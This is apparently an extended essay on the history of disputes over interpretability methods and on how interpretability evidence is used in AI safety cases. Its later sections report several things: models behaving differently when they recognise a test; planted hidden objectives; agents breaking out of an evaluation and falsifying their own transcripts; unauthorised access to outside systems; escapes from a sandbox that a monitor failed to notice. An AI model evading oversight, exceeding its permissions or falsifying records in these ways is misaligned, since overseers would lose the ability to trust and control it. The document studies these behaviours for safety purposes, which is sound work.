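An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompt. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. Inspecting the training data is the strongest of the checks because it does not depend on any interpretability method.

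In another case, a calculator tool was rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. An attribution graph, which traces how SAE latents affect an output, also pointed to an earlier calculation ending in 91. Attribution graphs are a different method, but they rely on latents whose meaning is also disputed.

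The researchers also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn each edit into a steering direction. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-finished couplet changed the rhyme about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited version had no effect on Opus 4.6. In another toy test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased odd answers more than a random direction did. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and did not reappear in the public version of the model.

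Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Anthropic reported signs of this belief on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked that the measure rose when they steered the model towards the belief and fell when they steered it away. More realistic prompts gave equal or lower rates in all eleven tests, although several differences were within the noise. The researchers treat the measure as suitable for comparisons, not as an estimate of how strongly the model believes something. They also acknowledge that a linear probe or asking the model directly might detect the same thing.

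These checks make the findings more credible, but do not show that anyone needed an NLA to reach them. Karvonen and colleagues described four of the behaviours to two older Claude models, without the explanations, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published explanation was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. People who knew the answers wrote the descriptions, which may have helped the models. Even so, the NLA may have contributed more by making researchers take a guess seriously than by supplying one they would have missed.

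The paper lists other limits. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a statement. The verbaliser may infer things that the activation does not contain, and it may be unable to put some information into words. NLAs also need a lot of compute because they write about 500 tokens for each activation, so applying them to every token in a text becomes impractical beyond roughly ten thousand tokens.

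### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens does not use a second language model. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that records how much each number later in a network changes when each number in an activation changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many tokens to get one fixed linear map per layer, which converts activations into words. The map can't supplement an activation with knowledge about the world, as a second language model could, but it produces individual words instead of sentences.

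Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, in October 2026. It sorts activations into clusters, fits a map to each and combines the maps with learned weights, which mostly remove clusters with poor readouts. It also filters out words judged spurious. In Anthropic's tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessors did, though the company presents the work as preliminary. Removing poor readouts could make the method look better than it is, so it needs to be tested against answers that were not used in the filtering.

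The J++ lens also takes a technique from another successor, the R-lens, which computes the derivatives with layer-wise relevance propagation. Since common versions of that method failed the randomisation tests for saliency maps, researchers should run the same tests on the new lenses.

### Verdict: open since September 2025

Fifteen months after Li and colleagues' paper, both sides accept that a fluent description can be wrong and that a text-only baseline is necessary. They have not established when a verbaliser adds something a good reader of the transcript would miss. The evidence that it does is strongest for secrets implanted by fine-tuning and weakest for the causes of ordinary behaviour.

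Researchers have tested verbalisers by comparing them with text-only baselines, removing the activations, and inventing facts that the verbaliser could not know. They have also checked a few findings by intervention or in training data. In the main experiments covered here, nobody trained a verbaliser on a network with random weights, a control that raised doubts about saliency maps and SAEs. Such a network still preserves much of its input, so a verbaliser might well produce sensible descriptions of what it was "thinking". Dingeto substituted an independent reconstructor in the artificial settings, and doing the same with the NLAs that Anthropic uses in its audits would be just as useful.

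## How the disputes ended, and how long they took

The eight disputes led to ten verdicts, because activation patching and the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) each raised two questions with different answers.

| Method | First challenge | Main reply | Test that came into use | Verdict, December 2026 | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Nie and colleagues, May 2018 | Binder and colleagues, November 2022 | Randomising the network's weights | Narrowed | about 54 |
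| Attention weights | Jain and Wallace, February 2019 | Wiegreffe and Pinter, August 2019 | Intervening on attention heads | Narrowed | 20 |
| Probes | Hewitt and Liang, September 2019 | Pimentel and colleagues, April 2020 | Random labels; removing the information | Narrowed | 17 (29) |
| Patching: location of facts | Hase and colleagues, January 2023 | Private discussion with Meng and Bau | Editing each layer in turn | Narrowed | about 10 |
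| Patching: single directions | Makelov and colleagues, November 2023 | Wu and colleagues, January 2024 | Testing on new examples | Narrowed | 2 |
| Circuits | McGrath and colleagues, July 2023 | Several, none decisive | Varying the ablation; random circuits | Open | 41 so far |
| SAEs: evaluation scores | Heap and colleagues, January 2025 | Chanin, May 2026 | Random networks; partly frozen SAEs | Settled | 16 |
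| SAEs: latents as the model's units | Paulo and Belrose, January 2025 | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026 | Several seeds; artificial data | Open | 23 so far |
| SAEs: usefulness | *AxBench*, January 2025 | Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026 | Prompting and linear probes | Narrowed | about 16 (20) |
| Verbalisers | Li and colleagues, September 2025 | Karvonen and colleagues, December 2025 | Asking the same question with the text alone | Open | 15 so far |

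The main figures run from the first challenge listed. The figures in brackets run from earlier, narrower warnings, which were Zhang and Bowman's 2018 tests of untrained networks and two negative results on SAEs from autumn 2024.

"About" before an end date means that another date would also be reasonable. The saliency dispute could be said to end in 2021, when Yona and Greenfeld defended guided backpropagation but agreed that a saliency map must depend on the network. The paper by Binder and colleagues is a better endpoint because several of them had invented one of the criticised methods. The end date for the dispute over the location of facts relies on third parties, and the one for the dispute over the usefulness of SAEs relies on a single paper by defenders of SAEs.

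The seven disputes that ended took a median of 16 months, or 20 if the earlier warnings count as the start. Both medians leave out the ongoing disputes, two of which have already lasted longer. A survival estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, includes the ongoing disputes and gives 17 months. All of these figures are rough because there are only ten cases.

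The table can't show whether disputes now end sooner. No later dispute took nearly as long to end as the one over saliency maps, but a dispute that began in January 2025 cannot have taken more than 23 months to end, and a slower one would still be open.

### What did the work

Randomised controls largely settled the disputes over saliency maps and SAE scores. Researchers had treated a picture or a score as a sign of what a network had learned, and they could test this directly by applying the same method to a network that had learned nothing. Random labels also started the dispute over probes, but interventions such as amnesic probing developed it further. Editing experiments settled the dispute over where facts are located by correcting the conclusions researchers had drawn from tracing, another kind of intervention.

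Simple baselines decided whether SAEs were more useful than other methods. They also helped end the dispute over attention, in which Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone needed attention weights when gradients were available. The text-only baseline has changed what counts as evidence in the dispute over verbalisers but has not ended it.

No theorem ended a dispute. Some theorems explained what experiments had already found. For example, a matrix argument explained why certain saliency maps ignore the chosen class. Others showed that a question was too loose to have a useful answer. Pimentel and colleagues showed that a perfect probe would measure only a fact about English, and Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can match almost any algorithm to a network. Researchers then argued about how to restrict the question.

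All six narrowed disputes involved splitting a question in two, such as whether information is present and whether the network uses it. Splitting a question is almost what "narrowed" means. The dispute over single directions was the only one that narrowed almost entirely because of the split. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main numbers, so the two groups had few facts left to disagree about.

The dispute over attention is the clearest case of researchers moving on, which they did once transformers had replaced recurrent networks. It also fits under baselines and splitting, and the dispute over probes fits under controls, interventions and splitting. The dispute over whether SAEs are useful ended mainly through baselines, but some of the researchers involved had also moved on to verbalisers or simpler tools.

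### Does the field correct itself?

Both sides accept an answer to seven of the ten questions, and people with a stake in the criticised method often helped to reach it. Geiger co-wrote both the criticism of patching single directions and the reply, and Chanin advised against two tests from a collection that Chanin had helped to create. This is good evidence that researchers in the field can change their minds, but weaker evidence that they do so efficiently, because a dispute counts as ended only once insiders agree, so every ended dispute will involve them.

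*Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a set of notes to a comic song about interpretability, gives a less flattering account of the SAE disputes. The songwriter, who also co-wrote *AxBench* and the reply to Makelov and colleagues, recalls that most negative evaluations of SAEs carried little weight until influential insiders became critical, and that opinion then changed abruptly. The songwriter is hardly neutral, having called the convergence on SAEs premature in August 2024. The dates also fit the explanation that people were responding to accumulated evidence. Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAEs a lower priority only two months after *AxBench*, and a member of its team attributed the change to many results together. It is hard to tell whether the evidence or the influence of the critics changed people's minds.

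A second reading is that the field moves on before it has an answer, which is true of the larger questions. Researchers never measured how often ordinary attention heat maps mislead, and they began building verbalisers while the dispute over SAE latents was still open. Most of the answers they did reach are about what a method fails to show. For instance, they know that a successful edit does not show where a model stores a fact, but they can't find the location from that alone.

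### The random network from 2018 to 2026

The remaining interpretation is that researchers have to relearn the same control, a randomised baseline, for each new method. Conneau and colleagues ran probes on untrained networks in May 2018, and Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks to test saliency maps five months later. Heap and colleagues applied the control to SAEs in January 2025, citing the saliency tests as a precedent. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. The main experiments on verbalisers still lack such a control.

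Bricken and colleagues had already run the control on an SAE in 2023, so researchers applied the lesson to SAEs earlier than the gap of almost seven years in this timeline suggests. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents responded to a single word, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training the transformer had produced a richer structure than the text alone would. In the larger models that Heap and colleagues tested, the usual scores did not show this difference.

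Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method for finding single directions, has a similar history. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, its developers compared it with random baselines from their earliest work, and the structure it found in random networks did not generalise meaningfully to new cases. That reassurance did not extend to the more flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues tested later.

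Researchers ran the random-network control on a small model or with a restricted method, got a reassuring result, and had to run it again when the models grew or the method became more flexible. They also have to decide again what counts as passing. A saliency map that looks the same on a random network is usually a bad sign, whereas a probe should find some information there. Heap and colleagues allow that an SAE might correctly describe the simple computation a random network performs.

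The table contains only methods that someone challenged in public, so it can't show how often interpretability methods fail. It omits any method that passed its controls without attracting attention, and any bad method that nobody checked. It also leaves out disputes about particular findings. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. In 2025 a third paper found that both were partly right but that their experiments were not comparable. There may be many more such contradictions that no later paper has resolved.

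### A salmon in a brain scanner

Critics mostly diagnosed problems in one method at a time. In December 2025, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposed a common diagnosis. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, who had worked together on counting the valid circuits in toy networks, wrote the paper with Dirupo, and the four revised it in November 2026.

The title refers to a brain-imaging study by Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* (2012), the researchers needed something with several kinds of tissue to test their scanner. They tried a pumpkin and a small hen, then bought a whole salmon and ran the complete experiment on it. They showed the dead fish pictures of people in social situations and asked it how those people felt. They didn't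 use the data until one of them wanted an example of bad analysis for a seminar.

A brain scan consists of up to 130,000 small volumes called voxels, and the software tests each one for activity. If each test has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, about 130 voxels in a scan that size will seem active even when none are. The salmon's scan showed activity in the brain and spinal cord, but none after correction for these false alarms.

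Running many tests is only one way to get such a result. Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as an estimate, which can be wrong for several reasons. Let e be a candidate explanation, such as a circuit, and q a question about the network, such as what it outputs when someone removes a given attention head. The error of e is

L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

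where D measures how far apart the two answers are. Researchers have to choose which questions to ask, which explanations to consider and how to measure the error. Even then, four things can go wrong:

- Estimation error: with limited data, the best-scoring explanation may not be the one with the lowest true error.
- Misspecification: every explanation under consideration has a high error, because the network does not work in any of those ways.
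- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations tie for the lowest error.
- Mismatch: the researcher measures one thing and claims another.

A tiny network shows how a tie can arise. It has one input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal units, A and B, that both copy X. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a circuit, researchers hold every unit outside it at 0.

| | Output for X = 0 and X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
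|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, all three circuits have zero error. Choosing the smallest doesn't help, because A and B are mirror images of each other. When each unit is forced to 1, only the circuit with both units still has zero error. Méloux and colleagues show that adding tests can never increase the number of explanations with zero error. In a language model, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidates.

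### Mismatches and ties

In most of the disputes that ended, researchers had claimed that a method showed why a network gave its answer or what it had learned, when the method measured something more limited. Saliency maps measure a slope or a share of a total, attention weights measure where a network reads from, probes measure what information is present, and causal tracing measures where information travels. An SAE's interpretability score measures how well a label predicts when a latent is active.

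All three open disputes involve ties between competing explanations. Several circuits pass the same test, SAEs trained with different seeds divide up the same activations differently, and a reconstructor can recover an activation equally well from a false description or a true one. Two of the disputes also involve other problems: circuits vary with the examples used to find them, partly because of estimation error, and SAEs would be misspecified if networks did not store concepts as sparse sums of directions.

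This may explain why some disputes end and others don't. Researchers can fix a mismatch by claiming less, but a tie lasts until someone finds evidence that breaks it or people stop asking for a single answer. The dispute over single directions was also about a tie, and it ended when both groups accepted that a network can have several correct descriptions. The dispute over the usefulness of SAEs doesn't fit this scheme well. SAE reconstructions lose information, which is a form of misspecification, but the main complaint was that simpler methods worked better.

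Méloux and colleagues give a larger role to ties, where the evidence fits several explanations equally well, and call this non-identifiability the common root cause. They would include causal tracing, because the effect of restoring an activation is a well-defined number but doesn't single out one place where the network stores the fact. The two classifications are compatible, since when a claim goes beyond the measurement, the measurement often fits several possibilities. "Mismatch" is the more useful label if a researcher can simply restate the claim, but a researcher who needs the stronger claim to be true will get more use from "non-identifiability".

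### A test with a hundred random networks

Méloux and colleagues turn the randomised control into a statistical test. The researcher applies a method to the trained network and to B random versions of it. If k of the random versions score at least as high as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

With 20 random versions, none of which matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

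They tried this on probes for three properties, with 100 random networks each time. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random versions kept the trained word vectors, which by themselves explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers the difference was far too large to be due to chance, so in this case the control supported the probing result.

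Méloux and colleagues write that when the weights are fully random, "no dead salmon artifacts can remain", which is too strong. At a threshold of 0.05, the test still allows false alarms up to 5% of the time. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers also brings back the problem of multiple comparisons, which the dead salmon study illustrated. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 12, which requires a p-value of about 0.004, but 100 random networks cannot give one below 0.0099. The test also doesn't rule out that a probe detects something other than what it is meant to. A deception probe that has learned to detect a certain phrasing could easily do better on a trained network than on a random one, and so pass the test.

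Under the paper's other reporting rules, researchers should state which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They should report how much error remains in the best explanation and, if several explanations fit, describe them all. They should also show how the result varies with seeds, data and analysis choices, compare it with a suitable random control, and say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. Much of this takes little compute, because many of the controls need no retraining. The rules are not meant for exploratory work that only generates hypotheses.

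### Better methods or better statistics?

Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting the size of probes or adding random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. Recognising them as statistical remedies would make them easier to apply consistently. This is their answer to the possible objection that these failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will remove them.

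This is persuasive for probes and SAEs, but a recent improvement to natural language autoencoders (NLAs) shows that the two remedies overlap. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that the usual training makes an NLA's descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but adds more unsupported details. That training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructor's single best guess is close to the real activation, and descriptions with different meanings can get the same reward.

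Suppose that activations are single numbers. One description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often. Another fits 0 three quarters of the time, and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. For both, the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so both descriptions get the same reward. Chen's method is better because it models the whole distribution of activations that fit a description, which differs between the two. In tests on three families of models, it kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

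### What other sciences changed

Brain imaging responded to its critics fairly quickly. Scientific American reported the salmon researchers' own estimate that 25% to 40% of published studies lacked correction for multiple comparisons when they presented their poster in 2009. By 2012, when the salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, the figure was 10%. The poster wasn't the only pressure for change, since Vul and colleagues also published a well-known attack on "voodoo correlations" in social neuroscience in 2009. The remedy was also unusually simple, because correction methods already existed and researchers only had to use them.

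Psychology had a harder problem, closer to the one in interpretability. In 2011 Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn warned that undisclosed choices in collecting and analysing data could make almost anything look significant, and no single correction fixes that. Brain imaging had this problem too, and in 2017, eight years after the salmon study, Poldrack and colleagues were still setting out how to make the field transparent and reproducible. Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over both fields because they can inspect and alter every part of the system they study and make as many random copies of it as they like.

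Interpretability researchers have not yet agreed on common standards. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism that the community would use to develop guidelines. One example they draw on is MIAME, a 2001 standard for reporting experiments on gene activity. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

There is little evidence on whether interpretability papers now report the controls that came out of these disputes. The closest is an audit by Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, which checked ten papers for the assumptions behind their causal claims. None had a section stating these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal evidence without explaining why, and only two, both critiques of existing methods, clearly separated these questions.

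The audit is a weak guide to current practice. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers to illustrate their argument, and all date from 2023 or 2024, before the disputes over SAEs. They also misidentify the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied as GPT-2, so the individual ratings are worth checking. The two raters of a larger sample of 30 papers also found no dedicated section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found one in the main text.

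Nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability papers include a randomised control, so the field has no figure to compare with the fall to 10% in brain imaging. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still listed cherry-picked examples among the field's problems, and wrote that researchers were not yet optimising for reproducibility.

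## Interpretability evidence in safety cases

The disputes matter most when a developer cites interpretability evidence as a reason to release a model. That reasoning belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways, but AI companies have only recently begun to write them.

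### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this model will not sabotage our code while our engineers use it". The evidence might be test scores, audit results and logs. The argument connecting them is that the model would need the ability, the inclination and a way past the company's monitors to do damage, and that the evidence makes at least one of these unlikely. Most of the disputes since 2018 have been about the step from evidence to conclusion, such as inferring that a model is not deceiving us because a deception probe has an AUROC of 0.99.

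Interpretability could help in four roles, which place very different demands on it. An auditor can use it to find faults before release, and even a tool that is often wrong can be useful here because the auditor can check each lead by other means. Investigators can use it after an incident to explain why a model acted as it did, but a plausible, false explanation could lead them to fix the wrong thing. A monitor can read a model's activations during use, which requires a method that is accurate and inexpensive to run over millions of conversations. A developer can also cite a clean result as evidence that no fault exists, which is the hardest role because a clean result provides no leads to check.

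### What a claim of no fault would require

The most ambitious hopes for interpretability concern the last role. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. In its first scaling policy, from 2023, Anthropic suggested that developers of more dangerous models might have to use interpretability to show mechanistically that catastrophic behaviour was unlikely, and called this an unsolved research problem.

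A year later the company explored what such an argument might look like in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which concerns models that could enable catastrophic misuse or act autonomously in dangerous ways. One sketch relies on interpretability. Another relies on control (safeguards that would work even if the model tried to cause harm), and the third considers whether training would have given the model any incentive to cause harm. Anthropic presented the sketches as hypothetical examples, not policy, and conceded that none fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

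The disputes show how much a safety case based on interpretability would need. The developer has to specify which internal state counts as planning sabotage, or there is nothing definite to look for. The method has to cover nearly everything the model represents, but two SAEs trained on the same activations of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. It also has to recognise faults that arise by themselves in training, and researchers have mostly tested their tools on faults they planted. Finally, the developer has to show that training did not teach the model to look clean. In 2019, Pruthi and colleagues trained models to produce clean-looking attention weights by adding one term to the training loss.

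### A detector and a 5% chance of a fault

Some invented numbers make the difficulty clearer. Suppose that before any test, a model has a 5% chance of containing a hidden fault. A detector raises an alarm for 95% of faulty models and, wrongly, for 1% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 such models, 500 are faulty, and the detector catches 475 and misses 25. Of the 9,500 sound models, 95 set off a false alarm and 9,405 pass. A model that passes is therefore faulty with probability

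25 / (25 + 9,405) ≈ 0.3%

and one that sets off the alarm is faulty with probability 475 / (475 + 95), or about 83%.

Now suppose the developer measured the 95% detection rate on planted faults, and the detector catches only half of natural ones. It then misses 250 faulty models instead of 25, and the chance of a fault after a clean result is 250 / (250 + 9,405), or 2.6%. In the worst case, the detector does no better than it would on a random network, and raises the alarm equally often for faulty and sound models.

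| Detector | Chance of a fault after a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of faults | 0.3% | 83% |
| Catches 50% of faults | 2.6% | 72% |
| No better than on a random network | 5% | 5% |

If a test catches 50% of faults instead of 95%, its alarms mean nearly the same thing, but its clean results are far less reassuring. An alarm's weight depends on the share of faults caught, which falls by about half, while a clean result's weight depends on the share missed, which rises tenfold, from 5% to 50%.

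The share of faulty models that a detector misses is also the harder number to measure. If a detector caught all 20 faulty models in a trial, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would put the chance of a fault after a clean result at 0.7%. Running such a trial on frontier models would require 20 with serious, confirmed hidden faults that arose naturally, and nobody has that many.

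Nanda made much the same argument in a 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Current methods make errors that researchers cannot yet measure, so failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. Nanda still wanted interpretability as one of several layers of defence, and the table supports that, since even the mediocre detector's alarm deserves an investigation. In the later talk on DeepMind's pragmatic programme, Nanda called the aim of proving that a model contains no deception "pretty narrow" and gave a different example of what the field could do. If a model puts a security hole in important monitoring code, people will need to establish whether it was confused or malicious before they can respond properly.

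### The auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of fault-finding, which Marks had in mind when discussing baselines for SAEs. The researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the models that score its answers. Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model.

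Researchers planted a hidden objective in a model and had four teams look for it. Three teams found it, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only query the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. The researchers claimed that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, and the evidence for this is as strong as any in the field because they already knew the right answer.

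It is harder to say how much of the success was due to interpretability. Unlike the losing team, the winning teams had both the weights and the training data, and searching the data worked well on its own. The later version of the game, which tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs), separated the effect of interpretability from that of data access. Without training data, automated auditors won at most 15% of the time with an NLA and far less often without one. Even with the NLA, they missed a serious planted fault more than five times out of six. If they missed natural faults at the same rate, a clean result would lower a 5% chance of such a fault to no less than about 4.3%, even if there were never a false alarm.

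### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the test it recognised

Behavioural tests can mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested, and adding more tests will not fix this. Nanda's talk gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a perfect score on Anthropic's misalignment tests until researchers suppressed its recognition of them. It then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The researchers suppressed this recognition by subtracting a direction, calculated as the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user.

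The modest claim was that the perfect score partly reflected the model's awareness of the test. The evidence comes from an intervention, so it doesn't have the usual weakness of probes. But a hard enough push in any direction can make a model erratic, so a comparison with random directions matters. The conclusion depended heavily on the method, since behaviour alone could hardly have shown what the model would do if it believed the situation was real. The 8% figure doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because it was measured with part of the model's activations subtracted, and customers use the model without that change.

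This is probably the most persuasive use of interpretability in a release decision so far, and it counted against the developer's own good result. A company has much less reason to accept that its tests overstated a model's safety than to accept that the model is safe. The problem has grown since then. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, 96% of the time, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

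### What the published risk reports rest on

In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot of a full safety case for misalignment, and knew of no comparable document from another leading developer. Anthropic judged the risk to be "very low, but not fully negligible", and METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the document. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work on Claude Opus 4, which drew on information from hundreds of people and covered nine representative routes to catastrophe. The usual plan had been to base a safety case on a model's limited capability, its good alignment or the controls around it. Bowman found this inadequate for current models, which could already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them.

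Interpretability plays a supporting role in the later documents. In an early 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed "exploratory interpretability" as one of at least six reasons to think that the model could not have undermined its own alignment assessment. The others included the model's unreliability on complex tasks, its measured ability at sabotage, and exercises with deliberately misaligned models.

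Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a more elaborate structure of eight claims. The third is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across the board, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is very unlikely. Four sub-claims support it:

- Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experience with deliberately adversarial training makes it somewhat unlikely.
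- It is somewhat unlikely that the training of these particular models produced it.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Interpretability comes in through the alignment assessment, though none of the eight claims mentions it in its heading. The assessment plays the role of the detector in the invented example, and the first three sub-claims help set the prior.

Each sub-claim is weaker than the conclusion, so each has to add evidence that the others don't provide. How much they add depends on whether they would fail together. If two detectors each catch half of all faults and their mistakes are independent, clean results from both lower the chance of a fault from 5% to about 1.3%. If they miss the same faults, the second result adds nothing and the chance falls only to about 2.6%. A model that recognises tests could defeat several kinds of behavioural evidence at once, and Anthropic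 lists as a limitation of its assessment that the model may be more aware of being evaluated than Anthropic believes. Internal evidence is valuable here mainly because it might fail for different reasons than behavioural evidence.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, uses analysis of model internals to check the behavioural tests, which provide most of the support for its argument. The analysis appears under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment" and takes up about four of the assessment's 49 pages. Page counts are a crude measure of importance, since four pages could contain decisive evidence.

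In that document, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Neither kind of test had prompted the change, and people had discovered the behaviour by looking at what the models did.

### "Aware that these actions are transgressive"

Some individual findings rely more heavily on interpretability. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A reader can verify the actions from transcripts, but the claim about awareness depends almost entirely on the analysis of internals. Whether the model was aware matters in practice because clearer rules would help a model that doesn't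 know it is breaking a rule but would do little for one that knows and continues anyway.

White-box analyses (those that look inside the model) of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the series, show what such evidence can consist of. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary, Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network and used gradients to find the latents that mattered to an action. The labels on these latents included "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

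The SAE disputes give good reasons to be cautious about labels like these. A "security bypass" latent should be active on any text about getting around security, including a transcript in which a model does so, even if the user authorised it. It is more informative to compare two transcripts in which the model takes the same actions but breaks a rule in only one. If the latents differ, and suppressing the difference changes what the model does, the word "aware" has some support.

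### After an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Interpretability was a natural tool for explaining why, but it seems to have contributed nothing. Henry (2026) notes in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear nowhere in METR's 91-page account or OpenAI's 51-page one. METR's investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They found that the agents had researched how to edit their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained successful small-scale falsifications. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

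Henry sees this as a reason to read activations, which the agents could not have edited in the same way. That seems right in principle, although nobody has shown that today's tools could explain an episode of that length and complexity. The incident also supports simpler measures. OpenAI believes its existing monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

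Anthropic later published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It had disclosed three of them in July, after an automated search of roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have had internet access. The search missed a further set of transcripts with such access, and the company found the fourth incident when it went through those in August. The first search could not have detected any incidents in the transcripts it missed, and nobody could have known from its results that it had missed them.

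### As written reasoning becomes less informative

Most monitoring of AI agents today uses a second language model to read what the agent does and what it writes while reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several laboratories and institutes, recommended investing in this approach, but warned that it lets some misbehaviour through and may be fragile. The warning now looks justified. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that such monitoring depends on and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected. (Goldowsky-Dill also trained some of the deception probes discussed earlier.)

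凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. It also describes a test in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so unnoticed escapes were about 16% of the total. The test used a version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

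Anthropic's interpretability team shares the concern, and gives it as one of several reasons for changing course over the past year. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but that this had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey cites the growing ability of Mythos 5.2 to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the need to explain incidents. The team has had more success turning activations into text than reaching a full understanding of models, and Anthropic now uses such tools in its production monitors. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

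Monitoring shows how high that bar is. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If the rate were 0.01%, a million completions would include 100 bad ones. The good detector from the invented example would catch 95 of them and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be genuine. A detector that would be excellent for auditing a single model is only a first filter here, and something else has to sort through the roughly 10,000 alarms.

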